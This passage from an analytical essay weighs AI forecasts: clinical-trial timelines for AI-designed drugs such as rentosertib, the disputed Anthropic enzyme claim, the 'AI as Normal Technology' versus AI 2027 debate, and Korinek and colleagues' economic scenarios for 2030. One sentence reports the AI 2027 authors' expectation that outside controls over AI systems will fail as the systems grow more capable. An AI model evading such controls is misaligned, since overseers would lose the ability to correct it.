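The company's AI chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The 18-month figure comes from the discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The usual 3 to 5 years comes from a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Insilico's own researchers put the usual time at 2.5 to 4 years in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, which makes the saving look smaller.

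Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase III dose of rentosertib in September. The trial's lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of phase III to approval, "under favorable conditions". The drug would then reach the market eight or nine years after it entered phase I. AI probably saved one to three and a half years, but the whole process would still take about ten years.

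Cancer drugs take longer. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the three phases last 10.8 years on average, and fewer than 5% of drugs get through all of them.

### If discovery took no time at all

These figures allow a rough calculation of what faster discovery is worth. Take four years from target to candidate, the middle of the usual range, and 10.8 years of trials. (This leaves out the safety tests between the two and the regulator's review, and most other drugs have shorter trials than cancer drugs.)

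| | Discovery | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 10.8 years | 14.8 years | |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 10.8 years | 10.8 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant discovery, trials half as long | 0 | 5.4 years | 5.4 years | 2.7 times |
| Instant discovery, trials in one year | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 14.8 times |

If discovery were instant but trials took as long as they do now, the first new cancer drugs would reach patients just after Amodei's ten years ended. Many more might follow, because AI could supply far more candidates, but patients would see little benefit within the decade. A tenfold speed-up from target to patient requires trials that take no more than about 18 months.

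Amodei expects clinical trials to be short. He thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay, but he blames much of the slowness on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs that clearly work. COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. He expects each drug to take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts if the first one fails. He adds that people generally use a medicine once regulators approve it, which is not true of every technology.

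This argument works well for diseases that run their course quickly. During the pandemic, enough people caught COVID within a few months to show that the vaccines worked. But researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill. If the drug has a bigger effect, they need fewer people, but the disease doesn't appear any sooner. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will replace some of this waiting. It is unclear whether regulators would accept them for a drug that millions of healthy people might take for decades.

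Fewer failures would reduce the number of candidates needed for each approved drug, but not the time a successful drug spends in trials. If 5% of candidates succeed, developers have to start 20 for each approval. Doubling the phase II success rate from 40% to 80% would cut this to ten. Fewer failures would save time when developers have to learn from one attempt before starting the next. If trials take 5.4 years per attempt, three attempts in a row take about 16 years, so a drug that works the first time could arrive more than a decade sooner.

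Developers could also test many candidates at once. If each has a 5% chance of success and they fail independently, 20 candidates give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give over 99%. But candidates for the same disease often rest on the same theory of its cause, and if that theory is wrong, all 100 will fail.

### Human trials of AI-designed drugs

So far, AI seems better at designing molecules than at choosing the right biological target. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with phase I results succeeded (87%), but only four of the ten with phase II results did. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. According to *Drugging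 the Undruggable in Oncology*, AI has not yet reduced the risk of failure in phase II.

The phase II sample is too small to show whether AI-discovered drugs do better than ordinary ones. Four successes out of ten give a standard 95% interval of 12 to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could succeed much less often than ordinary ones or nearly twice as often. The interval for phase I, 68 to 97%, lies above the historical range. But the cancer review cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The count also includes old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and these drugs had presumably passed safety tests before.

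Individual failures fit the same pattern. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that REC-994, a drug from Recursion, showed limited efficacy. DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a good safety record in phase I, but its developers dropped it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, such decisions often depend on efficacy, competition and business strategy rather than problems with the molecule itself.

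Rentosertib is a more interesting test because researchers had never linked its target to fibrosis before. In the phase II trial, doctors in China randomly assigned the 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses, so each group had about 18 people. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. After 12 weeks, capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

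That is a difference of 118.7 ml, and doctors consider about 80 ml enough to matter to a patient. But the 95% intervals are wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Combining them gives a rough interval for the difference of −11 to 248 ml, which just includes zero. The results for quality of life were largely inconclusive. The trial was mainly meant to test safety. These results justify a larger trial, but they don't yet show that the drug works.

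The phase III trial described in Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) should settle this. It is randomised and double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. If it succeeds, it will be evidence, from one case, that AI can pick a new drug target that helps patients.

### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

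Amodei's argument depends more on discoveries like CRISPR than on individual drugs, and in September 2026 his company, Anthropic, claimed a step towards such a discovery. It had set up a biology laboratory that spring to find out whether general AI models could speed up such work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found an unusual enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

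Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how the scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent then found repeating DNA, similar to the repeats that led to the discovery of CRISPR, next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

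Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei wrote that it might be a new way of editing genes, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, said the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. According to a Russian-language report in The Insider, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers on the enzymes, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. He says he first found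 the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found on its own.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see them. The first claim doesn't contradict Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. Outsiders can't check the other two without access to the company's records.

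If Mestre's drafts influenced Claude, the 21 hours are weak evidence of how fast AI can make discoveries. If they didn't, two groups found the same thing in the same data, which supports Amodei's view that some discoveries can be made by anyone who looks. But the search sped up only the first step. People noticed the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s, and the 25 years that Amodei counts as delay came afterwards, while they worked out what the repeats were good for. A fast search would not have shortened those years unless AI also sped up that later work.

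### What can be checked before powerful AI exists

Several of Amodei's premises can be tested now. One test is whether the success rate of AI-discovered drugs rises clearly above 40% or stays near it as more of them finish phase II. Another is whether regulators approve a drug with a large effect in about a year when there is no pandemic. If AI systems find new laboratory tools, biologists elsewhere will start using them, as they did with CRISPR.

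Evidence about the length of clinical trials is more useful for checking the forecast than the performance of today's AI, because it depends less on how capable AI becomes. Poor results from today's AI would not refute the forecast, since Amodei is describing much more capable systems. But if AI delivers excellent drugs and they still take eight years to reach patients, his forecast of 5 to 10 years will look doubtful even to someone who expects powerful AI soon.

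The predictions about cancer deaths and infectious disease can be checked against national health statistics, but only after powerful AI arrives. Even then, the central claim will be harder to judge, because it compares AI-driven progress with what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100 years, which nobody will observe. The predictions of "biological freedom" and a better "baseline experience" are too vague to judge conclusively.

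The doubling of lifespan will take longest to confirm. A 70-year-old who starts treatment in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2115. Amodei hopes for biological markers of ageing that would show much sooner whether a treatment works, and that would stay reliable once drug developers start targeting them. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' estimated biological age on six "ageing clocks", which calculate it from such markers. Researchers can measure this change within months, but they will need decades to find out whether people with younger readings live longer.

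## AI as Normal Technology: the case for slow adoption

AI 2027 and Amodei's essay both assume that people will put powerful AI to use within a few years of its arrival. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this to take decades. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to change most of economic life gradually, with people staying in control of it.

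Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter of the same name, they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also write that their thesis shouldn't gain supporters when a model disappoints or lose them after a breakthrough. News from AI laboratories is therefore a weak test of the thesis, and data on how firms use AI should be a better one.

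"AI as Normal Technology" describes the scenario Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, but gives no dates or probabilities. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, partly because they think choices by people and institutions could lead to radically different futures. That is consistent with their view, but it means nobody can grade them year by year, as readers graded Kokotajlo.

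### From invention to economic effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, product development and adoption, and they split adoption into what individuals do and what organisations do. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example, a measure and some causes of delay for each stage:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
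| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps users | Products work in tests but aren't reliable enough |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

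The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but "AI as Normal Technology" gives reasons to doubt that new ideas replace old ones as quickly. For decades the field neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems. The essay also refers to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to gain recognition in fields that publish more.

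A model that passes a test may still be a poor product. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the essay's point more generally, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work.

Self-driving cars had to be developed on public roads. Better software let companies test in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand their tests in each round.

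Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer product, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Organisations can delay adoption even longer. Air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

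### How factories switched to electricity

The essay's historical example is the electrification of factories. In the 1880s, a factory's steam engine typically turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and layout.

DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* dates the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to the 1870s. Edison was selling electric power in the 1880s. But in 1900 electricity still drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*. The economic historian Paul David, who made this delay famous, points out that productivity growth slowed markedly in Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913 (David 1990). He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos everywhere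 except in the productivity statistics, adapting a remark the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987.

The gains came in the 1920s, when factories adopted "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. Owners no longer had to design the building around a shaft, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and change the floor plan to suit the work, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains. Farsighted engineers had imagined much of this by 1900, but in David's account it took a long time to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and for enough architects and engineers to gain experience with the new designs.

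An IMF (2025) article describes similar reorganisations for other technologies. Steam power moved workers into factories, and computers required firms to reshape their administration.

How much of this delay AI will face depends largely on how much of it came from needing new buildings and how much from needing new know-how. An office can subscribe to an AI model and keep its building, so that part of the delay should mostly disappear. Acquiring the know-how is harder to avoid. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but keeps its fees, deadlines and approval steps is in roughly the position of the factory that replaced its steam engine and kept the shafts. But David (1989), a longer version of the paper, warns that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken very literally.

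The length of the delay also depends on where the count starts. The productivity gains from electricity came about fifty years after the dynamo and forty after Edison's first sales. If the count for AI starts with ChatGPT in late 2022, a forty-year delay puts the gains in 2062 and a twenty-year delay puts them in 2042. But someone who starts with the neural network research of the 1980s would expect the gains about now.

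### Weak links

Even a reorganised firm can't work faster than its slowest steps allow. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calls such steps "weak links". Suppose a job consists of ten steps that take an hour each, and AI makes nine of them instant. The job now takes one hour instead of ten, so a worker who spends the whole day on the remaining step can produce at most ten times as much. If AI eliminates a share *s* of the working time and the rest takes as long as before, the limit is:

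maximum increase in output = 1 / (1 − *s*)

| Share of working time that becomes instant | Maximum output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from this source |

Few jobs would reach the tenfold limit. If AI makes the nine steps it can do ten times faster instead of instant, output rises to only 1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times its original level. If the step that AI can't do takes four of the ten hours instead of one, the limit itself falls to 2.5 times.

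Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the parts of a workflow AI speeds up are unlikely to be its bottlenecks, because earlier software has already delivered many of the available gains. The bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints.

But a tenfold rise spread over thirty years means growth of about 8% a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries. So AI can have large effects despite weak links. Weak links limit those effects for as long as AI can't do some of the steps, and the limit rises very fast as AI learns to do the last ones. AI 2027 expects an AI that can do all the steps, so in its scenario weak links only explain why so little seems to change until shortly before that point.

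### The work that remains

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift to the steps that AI leaves to them. Narayanan says everything will change "yet mostly stay the same". He predicts that most work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them while they do it. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, after which machines did most physical work and people's jobs were almost entirely different.

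Narayanan's main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Demand for radiologists is now on course to grow for decades. Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI, and he wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks. If so, a calculation that adds up steps omits something, perhaps responsibility for the result or patients' trust.

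Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outperform people at most kinds of work. They think few real tasks benefit from huge amounts of calculation the way chess does. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on people to become the best possible forecasters, so much better forecasting should be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability grows with people's tools, which now include AI, and so isn't fixed by biology. This answer works for a forecaster who uses AI as a tool, but it is less convincing if the forecaster comes to contribute almost nothing.

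### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, argues that the essay focuses on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs a budget, meetings, IT specialists and staff training, whereas a doctor can ask ChatGPT to check a treatment plan without any of these, perhaps without telling the hospital. The team argues that AI needs little integration because people can consult it as they would a junior colleague. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

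Narayanan and Kapoor cite two surveys of doctors' use of AI. In one, by the American Medical Association, a majority used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In the other, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys probably asked different questions or reached different doctors. A timeline writer could use the first to argue that AI has already transformed medicine, or the second to argue that it has had little effect.

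Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use a new capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, less than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports their claim that products matter as much as models, but it also shows that a software update can remove some obstacles to adoption.

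The two teams also disagree about how to interpret the time people spend using AI at work. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. It estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. The AI 2027 team objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also expects the hours spent using AI to rise quickly.

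Unlike the dynamo, AI might help with its own adoption. It could redesign a workflow, fill in a regulator's forms or, as the AI 2027 team suggests, help persuade officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside AI systems, so better systems won't remove them. Both views could be right about different delays, since better paperwork would speed up a slow regulator but wouldn't shorten a long clinical trial.

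Narayanan and the AI 2027 team disagree partly about how much experience AI needs. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption will also slow invention. The AI 2027 team points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. If AI came to learn as efficiently as people do, the two decades spent on self-driving cars would be a poor guide to how long later projects will take. The team expects this efficiency to improve as other AI skills do, but gives no date in its reply for when AI will match people.

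AI 2027 depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the military, so it doesn't require most of the economy to move quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so the account of slow adoption in hospitals and courts in "AI as Normal Technology" hardly applies to them. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes suggests that the company has adopted AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they still expect outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence.

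### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Several of the signatories had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology before then. They expect people whose tasks it automates to mostly move to other tasks, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all.

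They also agree that AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after these predictions, Anthropic's disputed claim about the enzyme system was an early challenge to the one about science.

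Their disagreement is mainly about whether strong AGI is near. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagree about supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely largely on outside controls over AI systems, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail once the systems become much more capable than people.

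### What firms' use of AI showed in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Half of firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in under three years if it keeps growing by about 22% every eight months. Both periods are much shorter than the forty years that factories needed.

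But a count of firms gives a small shop the same weight as a large employer, and a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same weight as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. It may also miss workers who use AI without telling their managers. The electricity figure for 1900, "less than 5%", measured how much machinery ran on electricity, not how many factories had an electric motor. A fairer comparison for AI is its share of work hours, which was an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% in 2024, in the same range as the electricity figure.

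Large firms say they are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That fits a long delay between adoption and results, but profit is an imperfect measure of results. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers as lower prices. The figure also leaves out the size of the effect, so it would stay the same if the firms that already benefit started to benefit ten times as much.

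Software gives the clearest view of what happens between more work and more output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. The weak-links formula can reproduce these numbers. If coding accounts for 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, releases rise by the observed amount:

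1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Counting releases also misses software that firms build for their own use and improvements to existing programs. If AI leads to the extreme personalisation that Narayanan describes, many useful programs will have one user and no public release. Downloads are also limited, because people have only so much time for new apps.

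In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, report that average economic growth was part of why he accepted their view that AI affects work slowly, but that he did not accept their view of its risks. Although organisations take years to adopt a technology, someone who wants to misuse it can start at once.

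These figures are at most weak evidence against AI 2027, which also predicts gradual change in most firms before strong AGI. Data from inside AI companies would better distinguish the two views, because those companies face few of the usual barriers to adoption. If their code output multiplies while their research speeds up by only a third, weak links are still limiting research even where AI has spread fastest.

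## Three economic scenarios for 2030: growth, jobs and wages in one model

AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about how capable AI will become and how quickly people will use it, but neither calculates the effect on wages. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) feed assumptions of both kinds into one economic model and compare the results for 2030. Jones is Charles Jones, the economist who wrote about "weak links". The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude, published the paper in September 2026.

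The paper uses equations instead of a story to produce its set of scenarios. A user enters a few numbers about AI, and the equations return monthly figures for output, pay and unemployment. This makes it easier to see which assumption produces which result.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try the model, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. It may also take over ordering supplies and create a new task for the nurse, such as checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients by urgency.

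Five numbers describe what AI does to these tasks:

- **Capability:** the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect
- **Adoption:** how often people actually use AI when they do those tasks
- **Gain:** how much more productive AI makes the work
- **Automation:** how often AI does the work alone instead of helping a person
- **New tasks:** how much new work for people appears for each task that AI takes over

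Suppose law firms review 100 contracts. Under the assumptions of the paper's extreme scenario, they use AI for 60 of them. It does 54 alone and helps a lawyer with six, and no new work appears. In the substantial scenario, they use AI for 40, it does 30 alone, and there is new work equal to 7.5 reviews.

The model divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the roughly 62% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and not others such as builders and drivers. This split is coarse. For example, Anthropic suggests on its web page that displaced programmers might become nurses, but the paper's list of cognitive occupations includes the official category that covers registered nurses.

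### The production function

Within a single piece of work, people and machines are interchangeable, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Different tasks are much harder to swap, since extra contract reviews can't make up for a shortage of electricians. The main equation adds up tasks accordingly:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and ωᵢ is that task's share of spending before AI. The exponent σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which simplifies the equation a great deal. If xᵢ is the amount of task i as a multiple of the amount before AI, output as a multiple of its earlier level is:

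Y = 1 / Σ (ωᵢ / xᵢ)

This works like the weak-links formula. If tasks that account for half of spending become ten times as plentiful and the rest stay the same, output rises to only 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8 times its earlier level. Output can rise further only if people move from the plentiful tasks to the scarce ones, which in this model means office workers taking jobs in construction, transport or care.

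### How displaced workers find new jobs

When AI does a piece of work alone, everything the worker earned for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is tiny. When AI helps a worker, the work takes less labour, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it. With σ at 0.5, this extra demand uses about half of the labour saved.

Employers in the cognitive group first leave posts empty when people quit, and lay off workers only if that isn't enough. The unemployed then look for work in both groups, but they search less effectively outside their own. In normal times, an hour of searching in the other group is equivalent in the model to about ten minutes in their own. Korinek and colleagues derived this from American data for 2010 to 2019, when about one in seven people who found jobs changed groups. In the extreme scenario, the hour is equivalent to less than two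 and a half minutes, partly because so many people are looking at once. Korinek and colleagues assumed this figure because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for them to measure it.

### Which numbers the user chooses

Visitors to the web page answer five questions about capability, adoption, automation, the gain, and how long displaced workers need to find a job in a new occupation. The paper's scenarios also vary the supply of new tasks and the speed at which growing occupations advertise jobs.

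The researchers took the rest from data or earlier studies where they could. In the model, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and normal unemployment is 3.8%. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, starts at 60%. All three scenarios start from the same reading of AI use in mid-2026.

Two of the calibrated numbers are closer to judgement calls. One is how fast the supply of capital, such as data centres, grows when capital earns a higher return. The other is how slowly cognitive wages fall when demand for cognitive workers drops. The paper assumes that half of the remaining gap closes each year, but notes that economists don't agree on a value.

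### The three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
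| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
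| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The third row is the product of the first two. It clarifies what "half" of cognitive work means in descriptions of the substantial and extreme scenarios. In the substantial scenario, AI *could* do about half of it, but people use AI for only a fifth, while in the extreme scenario AI actually does about half.

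The extreme scenario barely reaches AGI as defined at the start, since AI can affect only half of the economy's tasks. Growth is also much slower than in AI 2027, although Korinek and colleagues name AI 2027 as one of the scenario's benchmarks. At 15.4% a year, the economy doubles every four and a half years, while in AI 2027 it ends up doubling every seven or eight months.

Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think even the slower of these is implausible. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Their example was a claim that people would be ten times richer in 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6% a year. The extreme scenario reaches about the same rate in its final year, since the paper's 15.4% is a logarithmic change, equal to about 16.6% in ordinary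 terms. But the scenario ends in 2030, so it requires that rate for only one year.

Most AI timelines that reach such growth rates assume that AI speeds up research, but research adds little to growth in this model. The share of income spent on research is the same with or without AI, so a third more output pays for about a third more research. New ideas also get harder to find as old ones accumulate. As a result, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

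This doesn't refute AI 2027, because the model has no loop in which better research produces better AI. Korinek and colleagues say the benefits of self-improving AI are already part of the gain that the user enters. The model therefore takes as an input the step that AI 2027 devotes most of its effort to defending. More than one economist who reviewed the draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

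### Why total pay hardly changes

Workers' total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. If output without AI in 2030 is 1, the extreme scenario gives:

- Without AI: 1 × 0.600 = 0.600
- With AI: 1.324 × 0.452 ≈ 0.598

Output is a third larger but the labour share is a quarter smaller, so total wages barely change. (The paper adds up wages directly and gets a rise of 0.5%.) Capital income rises 81%, from 0.400 to 1.324 × 0.548 ≈ 0.726, so the owners of capital receive almost all the extra output.

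The average wage still rises by 9.7%, because it counts only people with jobs. The share of workers with jobs falls from 96.2% to 88.1%, and 1.097 × 0.881 / 0.962 ≈ 1.005, the same 0.5%. The average also doesn't show that cognitive workers as a whole earn 31% less than they would without AI, while everyone else gains nearly the same total amount.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive group's income. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. They add that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

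If AI raises GDP by less, there could be less left to share after compensating workers who lose income. In one of the paper's variants, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly works alone and creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but total pay falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain, because automation moves the whole wage to capital even when it saves little.

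The wage results are also sensitive to the two judgement calls. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2% *below* the path without AI if capital is scarcer than the paper assumes, and 30.1% above it if capital is unlimited. If cognitive wages can fall at once, they drop by 42% and hardly any cognitive workers are unemployed. If they can fall only very slowly, they end up 2.8% higher, but 24% of cognitive workers have no job. The prediction that AI at this level would hurt cognitive workers therefore looks fairly robust within the model, but the prediction of 17.9% unemployment among them doesn't.

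### The survey of 10,980 Americans

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The questions matched the five inputs that users can set. For capability, respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worth a Nobel Prize.

The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight by 2030, which is between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median answers to the other questions are that people will use AI for 40% of what it can do, about half of this use will be automation, AI cuts the time for a suitable task by a third, and displaced workers will need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

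The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all the necessary questions. The median results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. These figures are model outputs based on people's answers, not predictions that anyone in the survey made.

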